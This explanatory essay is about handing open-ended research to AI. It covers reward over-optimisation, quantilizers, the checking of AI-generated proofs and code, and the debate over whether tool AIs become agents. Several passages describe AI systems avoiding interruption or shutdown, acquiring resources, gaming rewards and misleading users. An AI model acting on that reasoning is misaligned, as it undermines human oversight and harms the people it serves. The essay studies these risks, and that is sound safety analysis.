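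That hopeful result depends heavily on the errors being independent of V. In one of their counterexamples, V is standard normal, the proxy is unbiased at every value of V, and only middling candidates are scored with any error. The highest scores still go almost entirely to middling candidates with lucky errors, because such errors are more common than outstanding candidates. The expected V again returns to the average, even though the errors are light-tailed. Something similar could happen to the scientist if a reviewing model judged very good and very bad explanations accurately but was erratic about the rest.

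Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score highly on it. They also penalise the language model for straying from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, hoping to keep it within the range where the reward model is accurate. If the reward has heavy tails, some possible models earn an arbitrarily large average reward with almost no penalty, yet are no more useful than the original. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally gives an answer that mistakenly receives an enormous score. The proof shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce a different kind of model.

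They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the rewards were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards, though it covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, so the catastrophic case may well be uncommon for reward models like these.

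Over-optimisation may still be common. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising too hard against a reward model reduced true performance. They suspect that error and value depend on each other, so that answers chosen for their high error also have features that people dislike. For someone deciding how much search to allow, this dependence is probably a more practical worry than heavy-tailed error. Capping the score rules out heavy-tailed error, but it has a drawback if the real stakes are heavy-tailed too. For example, a capped reward gives a stock-trading system no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

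### No known answer to compare with

The scientist could check the code for her statistic by running it on a small table whose answer she already knew, but she has no known answer to check a new explanation against. She also can't confidently judge whether delegating is worthwhile, because she has no record of how often the system is right about similar questions.

Some new answers are easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in a minute. A programmer can likewise run a new program on test cases. In both examples, the person can quickly test the answer without knowing it beforehand or relying on whoever produced it.

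The scientist can use plates to test the system's explanations independently. If the system proposes that the rinse left traces of copper that protect the steel, she can prepare new plates with and without copper and put them in humid air. The test takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so she can test a few explanations but not fifty. She has to choose those few by how plausible they look. But plausibility is another proxy, and a system that has ranked its explanations by plausibility has already selected for ones that look more plausible than they are.

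A reviewer with fairly good judgement can still end up accepting mostly wrong explanations. Suppose she accepts 90 per cent of right explanations and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If half of the explanations she sees are right, 90 per cent of those she accepts will be right. But if only one in a hundred is right, which seems possible for ideas that contradict accepted theory, only about 8 per cent of those she accepts will be right. These numbers are invented, but for any reviewer who sometimes accepts wrong explanations, the share of accepted explanations that are right falls as right ones become rarer.

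She cannot judge an explanation by whether it agrees with accepted theory, because the theory predicted that these plates would fail sooner. If she rejected every explanation that conflicted with the theory, she would reject the right one along with the nonsense. But a good explanation has to account for this batch while preserving the theory's correct predictions for other batches, so she can use data she already has to check whether copper would have changed last year's results. This kind of check can rule out an explanation, but it does not show that a remaining one is true. Researchers have proposed other ways for people to check work they couldn't have done themselves, including debate between AI systems and breaking a question into smaller ones.

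### Means that serve many goals

An open-ended task also leaves the method open, and some methods are useful for almost any goal. More computing time would help the system explain the plates, and it would also help it design a bridge or win at chess. So would money, access to data, and not being switched off halfway through. Writers on AI risk call these convergent instrumental goals, because systems with different final goals could all adopt them.

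A system can have reason to avoid interruption even without a survival instinct. Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of finding the explanation if it runs to the end, but a 10 per cent chance of being stopped first, so its overall chance of success is 54 per cent. An otherwise identical plan that prevents anyone from stopping it has a 60 per cent chance. A search that ranks plans only by their chance of success will rank the second plan higher, whatever the goal. This applies even to modest goals, because a system that needs just one good explanation is still more likely to find it if nobody interrupts.

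The forum post *Tools want to become agents* extends this reasoning to systems that only give advice. When a user asks such a system for the best plan using the resources she controls, those resources include the system itself. If the system is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be to let it carry out the work. A commenter on the post gives a simpler example of a machine with two modules, each for a different kind of problem. The machine is asked to solve a problem of the first kind as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module online to lower the cost, but its owner needs that module the next day.

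Other commenters objected that this attributes too much to the system. One pointed out that a mapping program asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. Another wrote that a system's ability to model itself does not by itself give it goals. The author replied that even if a tool produces a plan and stops, exactly as instructed, the plan can still be one that turns the tool into an agent. Neither side had a particular system to examine, so the exchange mostly shows the argument's assumptions.

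This argument assumes that the system compares plans by their predicted results, including the effects on its own resources and the chance that someone will stop it. It also assumes that the search reaches plans of this kind, that the system or a person following its advice could carry them out, and that the score does not penalize them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield credit the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the observation that an AI's goal is set by its stated reward, which may differ from what people wanted. If the stated reward ignores how the system gets its resources, seizing them does not lower the system's score, just as breaking the vase did not lower the robot's.

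A program that rates one explanation at a time and keeps no plan meets hardly any of these assumptions. An agent that works for days, rents its own computing power and can read messages about when it will be stopped might meet most of them. So the argument shows which designs deserve concern, but not how likely any particular system is to behave this way.

### Searching less hard

If picking the very best-scoring option causes trouble, one response is to pick at random from a group of high-scoring options. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer that does this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the experiments that competent colleagues would propose, each weighted by how often they would propose it. It ranks these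 actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best-scoring tenth.

Because a quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, each action is at most 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. If every action does zero or more hidden damage, the expected hidden damage can therefore rise by at most the same factor. Suppose the colleagues' experiments cause an average of $5 of damage that the proxy ignores. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then causes at most $50 on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most $500. A maximiser has no such limit, since it may always choose an experiment that the colleagues would propose once in a million times, or never. The same bound applies to the convergent means, so if trusted colleagues almost never seize other people's equipment, a quantilizer with a moderate q will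 rarely do so either.

Unfortunately, the limit applies to rare good actions as much as to rare bad ones. If the colleagues come up with the right explanation once in 100,000 attempts, the quantilizer can choose it at most 1/q times as often as they do, even if the proxy ranks it first.

| Fraction q | Upper limit on expected cost, relative to the trusted distribution | Highest chance of choosing the right explanation |
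|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| 0.00002 | 50,000 times | 1 in 2 |

For an even chance of getting the answer, the scientist would have to accept a limit on harm of 50,000 times the usual level, which protects her from very little. According to MIRI's summary, agents of this kind reduce the benefits of very capable AI as well as the risks. They suit tasks where a moderate improvement on usual practice is good enough, but not a search for an explanation that hardly anyone would think of.

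She could instead draw a thousand times at q = 0.01, which would have about a 63 per cent chance of including the right explanation. If the draws are only suggestions to read, a bad one wastes a few minutes, but she has to recognise one right explanation among a thousand with nothing to compare it to. If the draws are experiments that the system carries out, each adds expected harm, and the limit on the total grows with every draw. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but a better algorithm doesn't change how rare an answer is in the trusted distribution.

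*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy may overrate actions but can underrate them only to a limited extent. If the proxy can underrate them without limit, the guarantee disappears. This matters for new ideas because a proxy based on what experts already find plausible may badly underrate an explanation that overturns their view.

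Carey tested quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations, in three simulated games, each with a proxy reward that could be exploited. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also did substantially better at hopping than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the pinball game where theory favoured them most. Carey's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but his detailed results are less favourable. In all three games, people could already demonstrate reasonable play, whereas the scientist has no demonstrations of the explanation she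 is looking for.

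## What happened when research and creative work were handed to AI

The scientist has no mechanical way to find out whether an explanation of her plates is right. Some people who hand over large tasks do have a checker, a procedure that accepts or rejects a result without relying on anyone's opinion. In 2026, AI systems finished a great deal of work that checkers could test at least in part. Experts thought much less of the results when researchers gave the systems open research questions without a checker. However, most of the reported successes come from the companies that make the systems, and even the strictest checkers did not test everything their users wanted to know.

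### Porting a program

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the Zig programming language. He hoped to fix its stability problems by moving it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes doing much of the rewrite with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he works there, so this is a company's report on its own product.

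The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his reasoning. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. He had ruled that out because users would gain nothing in the meantime. Instead, he decided to spend a week testing whether the model could do it, and talked to Claude for about three hours before writing any code.

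Sumner set the goal. A port has an unusually complete specification, since the new program should do what the old one did. The compiler could reject faulty code, but it couldn't check whether the program did the right thing. A package manager that installed the wrong version of a library would still compile.

The Rust port of Bun was also tested in everyday use. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has run on the port since a version released on 17 June, that it starts 10 per cent faster on Linux, and that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the change. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than that of any regular public release, which convinced him that the port was in use. His check doesn't show how many new bugs the port contains or how much repair work people did on it.

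### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model. It included versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that the model was working on about 4,000 problems.

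These figures do not give a success rate. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI judged which results were significant enough to publish, so a correct but minor answer may be missing and a wrong one may be included. It is also slightly unclear who set the goals. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians found some questions too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when a journalist asked.

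Sources disagree on how much of the release has a formal proof. Infobae cites the repository's figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), from the small French news site Actu Alt Plus, gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 per cent. The site may have counted families instead of manuscripts, since 162 is about 44 per cent of 372, which is close to the repository's figure. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports an OpenAI representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. At least half of the release therefore probably had no complete mechanical check when it appeared.

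Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one invalidated its central argument and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI says that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

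*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, suggests that other errors could spread in the same way. It lists major proofs that still need an independent check and finds that some manuscripts depend on other unverified ones. It also warns against mistaking a Lean proof of a companion result for a proof of the family's main claim. Counting the families that have some Lean code could therefore overstate how many main claims a computer has checked.

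*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a later check of 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. OSVerify, an AI proof-checking system, found significant mistakes in all 11, though the main conclusions held after revision. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints seem to come from more than one release, since they include a result on distances between points in the plane, a subject on which OpenAI had already announced a result in May. The findings therefore do not give an error rate for the October manuscripts, but they suggest that a correct theorem can come with a faulty proof.

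A clean review from another language model is also weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three AI systems found no errors in an early draft, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places.

People have read only part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. Andrew Sutherland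 of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### What a formal proof leaves to people

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the stated assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published Lean code with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with the code and finds places where the paper claims more than the code proves. In one lemma, the code requires stricter bounds on how quickly certain functions change, so it proves the lemma for a narrower class of functions than the paper claims.

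This mismatch may not matter for the main result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code represents a solution, just not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who wants to learn from the solution still has to work out which argument the computer checked.

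Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is new. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in August OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model, each with a Lean certificate. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI's first announcement had said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE also recalls that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The model had actually done a good literature search, finding existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list did not know about.

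People's contributions are clearer in a smaller project, *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), which studies a mathematical question about a component of language models. The researchers wrote the problem and the criteria for a complete answer, and an agent produced theorems without further help. The researchers then chose which theorems to keep, checked that the Lean statements matched the intended claims, and reorganised the code. They also decided to look for a counterexample, which the agent had not produced in its unaided runs. Given a one-line request, the agent found a 128-bit example on its first turn, and with further prompting it found a ten-bit one. People still chose the goals and criteria, much as Licklider had wanted.

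### Research questions graded by the people who wrote them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no such checker. They took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not find the answers online. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Researchers who had worked on each paper wrote its question without hinting at a promising approach, and later graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

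The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and access to the web. They handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing crashed machines. People intervened three times, to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

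The research was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no useful signal existed. Both reviewers found the literature reviews impressive, though, and noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own.

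The agents seem to have gone wrong mainly in deciding what to do next. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents did have a partial checker, an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. It gave feedback over about fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. The first reviewer's record is hard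 to interpret because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims that failed their tests, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. The agents' failure therefore doesn't look like over-optimisation, and closer monitoring for deception would not have prevented it. The study covered only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, but newer models may do better.

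### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Research ideas can look better than they turn out to be, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They had 43 researchers each carry out one idea for a study of language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers received their ideas at random and did not know the source. They could change experimental details but not the core method, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

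| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ones scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, since that difference was significant on every measure.

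The researchers spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ones. This might explain a little of the difference, although reviewers judged the code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original ideas. The model is also old, so the scores are weak evidence of how good AI ideas are now. Scores before execution were mostly weak predictors of scores afterwards, which may be a more lasting problem. If the same is true of explanations for the scientist's plates, picking the most plausible ones to test may be little better than guessing.

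### Why the comparison is uneven

These cases differ in who set the goals, who judged the results and how the results came to be reported, so the presence or absence of a checker may not fully explain why AI systems succeeded in some and failed in others.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who or what judged the result | Which results were reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Its creator | The compiler, then everyday use | One project, described by its owner after it was in use |
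| Manuscripts with Lean proofs | OpenAI, perhaps partly the model | Lean for the logic, people for the meaning | Those OpenAI selected |
| Manuscripts without Lean proofs | OpenAI, perhaps partly the model | OpenAI, then outside mathematicians | Those OpenAI selected |
| Two unpublished AI papers | The original authors | The original authors | Both main runs, whatever the outcome |
| 43 research ideas | The expert or AI system that wrote each idea | 58 blind reviewers | All completed projects |

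The last column probably matters a great deal, because Sumner might never have written about the port if it had failed, while Kirgis and colleagues chose their questions before they knew how the agents would do. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

The judges also applied different standards. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. One mathematician told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them, so a few valid proofs might well have failed the kind of review the two AI papers received. The agents would probably have passed if the reviewers in those papers had checked only whether the code ran and the numbers could be reproduced.

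Differences between subjects do not fully explain the contrast, because a similar one appears within AI research. Kirgis and colleagues cite other studies in which agents beat human experts at optimising small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. Both tasks are scored automatically. They are also narrower, and somebody has already reduced the goal to a number, so they have both an automatic checker and a complete specification.

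A checker may also help during training, before the user asks for anything. Developers can use automatic scores to train a model on many similar tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of AI research could bring rapid progress in the same way. Giving the scientist a checker today would help her reject bad explanations, so she could ask for more explanations. But if such training is why systems are good at proofs and code, the checker would not make her system better at proposing them.

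OpenAI's manuscripts allow a fairer comparison because the same model produced most of them by the same procedure. Reviewers could randomly sample main claims with and without Lean proofs and count the serious errors in each group. Any difference might still arise because the formalised results were easier from the start.

### A narrower range of ideas

None of these cases could show whether AI makes people's ideas more alike, because each result was judged separately. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested this with about 300 people who wrote very short stories. Some writers could get story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another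 than the stories people wrote unaided.

An invented example shows why this could matter in research. Suppose ten laboratories each try a different idea for a better coating, and each idea has an independent 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. If all ten instead ask the same assistant and receive the same idea, which has a 20 per cent chance of working, each laboratory's chance of success doubles, but the chance that any of them finds a better coating falls to 20 per cent.

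This example exaggerates the effect, since real suggestions are rarely identical, and stories of a few sentences are a poor guide to research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of research ideas that language models produce with the range in papers written by people. Rating ideas one at a time can't make this comparison, because each idea could seem novel while the whole set covers little ground. The paper also cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A laboratory that used AI both to suggest ideas and to choose among them might therefore narrow its range of ideas at both steps.

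The scientist would not notice any of this in her own work, where the system's suggestions may be better than what she would have come up with alone. She can write down her own explanations before asking for the system's, so that at least some of her ideas start from a different place than everyone else's.

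## Whether AI can stay a tool

The scientist could avoid some of the risks of an open-ended search by letting the system propose explanations and tests but never order anything itself. The system would then be a tool AI, and she would make every choice that affected the plates. Writers on AI risk have debated since at least 2011 whether this arrangement can last. For years they had hardly any working systems as evidence, but programmers now use agents widely enough that the predictions can be compared with what people do.

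### Karnofsky's planner

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for working on the safety of agents without asking whether AI had to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces this part of his critique. His example of a non-agent was Google Maps, which, as he understood it, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. Nothing in the program depends on whether she takes its advice, so nothing would lead it to deceive her.

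Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had already discussed a more powerful version. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, thought that advanced AI might well kill everyone. In an email to him, Karnofsky sketched a general planner in code, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

```
score = build_scoring_function(user_request)
best_score = 0
for each action in possible_actions:
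    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) > best_score:
        best_score = score(outcome)
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. The loop predicts what each action would lead to and keeps the one that scores highest. The last line displays that action in parts, with predictions for different times and conditions. An agent could run the same program with "execute" in place of "report". Karnofsky thought programmers could make this swap in practically all modern software, because choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps.

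Karnofsky treated the planner's data as fixed. If more data would help, the program could recommend collecting it and explain why. Once experience had shown that some steps worked as intended, people might let the program carry them out without review, so even this tool could gradually gain some autonomy.

Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that the planner would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He denied only that the program itself would have aims or a reason to deceive anyone.

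### What Yudkowsky thought was missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had argued in an earlier essay that even a system that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn and pick one answer from a vast number of possible ones, so it needs some standard for ranking them. Karnofsky quoted this passage and found it vague, because ordinary software also makes such choices without pursuing goals.

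Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both accepted that a planner needs a criterion, and Karnofsky's code has one in its first line, but they disagreed about what follows from this. Karnofsky argued that a program that ranks plans and prints the winner is not instructed to bring about a high score in the world, so describing it as wanting anything is a mistake. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that this harmless-sounding description leaves out most of the program, including how it understands the user, models the world, finds plans and explains them.

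The loop, for instance, can't run as written, because no computer can work through every possible action. A real planner needs shortcuts that find good plans without checking most of the others, so its answer depends on the search method as well as the score. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a solution, yet researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could match them would have to do original research and write its own code, which looking up routes on a map doesn't require.

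Explaining a program's recommendation to its user can also be difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check for themselves that the protein would fold as claimed. The programmers might then require plans that users understand, but the program would be choosing its words for their effect on the user's beliefs. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that he will kill himself if he reads that he will certainly die soon, so it tells him this, because his death would end the disease at no cost.

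That example works only if the program scores its own report by how the patient reacts. Karnofsky replied in the comments that a fixed routine with no score of its own could do the reporting. He applied this to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program would compute AIXI's policy, print it and answer questions about it, and people would carry out the policy only once it looked safe. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's score can refer only to what its sensors receive, so the scientist could ask it for pictures of intact plates but not for the plates themselves to be intact. He also doubted that any routine could explain a superhuman plan without considering which statements people would misunderstand.

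Karnofsky's answer seems good for a planner with a simple display but works less well for current language models. Many developers train these models partly on people's ratings, so the part that explains an answer has itself been optimised for how people react.

### What pulls tools towards agency

Tallinn pointed out that somebody could turn the planner into an agent by adding a simple loop that repeatedly queried it for the next step and then carried out that step. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably easy. Tallinn also expected competing groups to resent the time their planner spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, since the first reckless owner could probably win by following the planner's advice.

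Pressure could also come from the plans themselves, if the best plan is to let the system do the work, as Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents*. This might not be obvious from the plan. One step among many could be to copy the system's software into an agent, or to have people consult the tool often and always take its advice. People could also come to rely on the tool this way without any such plan. If the scientist orders every test that the system suggests, she and the system together behave much like an agent, even though the program only prints text.

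Making a tool more useful can also make it more autonomous. *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Nicholas Kees and janus proposing that people steer language models closely instead, illustrates this with a guided missile. A missile that flies only where someone pointed it will miss a target that moves. Letting it correct its own course makes it more useful because it then makes decisions that its operator would make too late. Its designers may have wanted only more hits, but they got them by letting the missile make some of the decisions.

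The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes the broadest case that tool AIs tend to become agents. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much a process can gain from speeding up one step. If a person's review takes half the time of each decision, an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The faster the machine becomes, the more its owner gains by dropping the review.

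| Machine's time per decision | Total with review | Total without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 times |

People can also add mistakes. In advanced chess, where each side is a person with a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

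The speed argument depends heavily on how long the rest of the work takes. A trading firm may lose its profit in the time it takes someone to read a proposed trade. The scientist's tests take 1,000 hours each, so a ten-minute review adds less than 0.02 per cent to each one, and she would save almost no time by removing herself.

Gwern also argues that a system becomes more intelligent by choosing its actions, because it can then choose what to learn from. A classifier trained on 99 dogs and one cat needs more examples of cats, and an agent can find them. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that were not in the human games it had learned from. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only communicate.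 He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The proof compares the best performance a tool and an agent could each reach, and leaves out the harm a wrong action could do. A hospital might sensibly buy a slightly worse system that cannot order drugs. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

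His argument about learning has a larger gap, because many of the "actions" he lists take place inside a computation, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to keep working on a hard question. A system can make these choices and still return only an answer. AlphaGo's games against itself affected nothing beyond the computers that ran them. His argument gives good reason to expect tools that do a lot of internal search, but much less reason to think they need authority over money or equipment. It is stronger where learning needs new data from the world. A system that could order its own coating tests would probably learn more about corrosion than one that had only last year's results.

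### Bounded services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to both a passive tool and one powerful agent. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, then delivers its result. Together the services could cover every task a general intelligence could do, including developing new services. AI could therefore improve quickly through research involving many systems and people, without any system rewriting itself.

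The scientist might use one service to propose explanations and another, from a different developer, to work out what each explanation predicts for last year's plates. A third could look for flaws, and a fourth could run the tests she approves. The fourth is an agent, but its task ends when it delivers the measurements, and none of the four needs a goal that continues after its task is done.

Drexler can therefore accept much of what Gwern says about action and learning. A service can use reinforcement learning and act within its task. He claims that customers pay for results on particular tasks, and that combining all the tasks under one system with a lasting goal adds risk but little value. In fast tactical work such as missile guidance or financial trading, he expected speed to favour direct AI control. Strategic decisions usually leave more time, so people can take excellent advice from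 AI and still decide for themselves.

The main difficulty is that a system can keep running indefinitely even if each of its parts is bounded. Suppose one service reads each result and starts the next task, and another renews the first whenever its time runs out. Every part stops on schedule, but the system as a whole could pursue one goal for months. The design stays safe only if someone controls which services can start others and for how long.

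The market has also developed somewhat differently from what Drexler described. The scientist can type all four of her requests into the same window, and one general model may answer them all. This is evidence against specialised services being the usual product, but weaker evidence against bounded services, because the model can still handle each request as a separate task.

### Explaining and predicting without goals

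Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, and his co-authors propose a stricter kind of tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would have no goals in the world and could act on it only through its answers.

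The system would report probabilities that take account of all the theories that fit the evidence. Suppose it gives a 50 per cent chance that copper protected the long-lived plates, 30 per cent that a technician swapped the labels, and 20 per cent that something else happened. The scientist asks whether new plates with copper will outlast plates without it. If the answer is 90 per cent likely to be yes under the copper theory and 10 per cent likely under each of the other two, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 per cent. A system that adopted only the leading theory would have reported 90 per cent. The same probabilities can help her choose a test, because the most informative test is the one for which the theories predict the most different results.

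Training a model only to predict text does not guarantee that it will have no goals. Gwern says he thought the danger from planning inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an earlier language model trained only on prediction, could imitate agents. Bengio and his co-authors want their system to treat a text as something to explain. If a manufacturer's brochure calls a coating excellent, for example, the system should infer that the manufacturer wanted to sell it, and separately estimate whether the coating is good.

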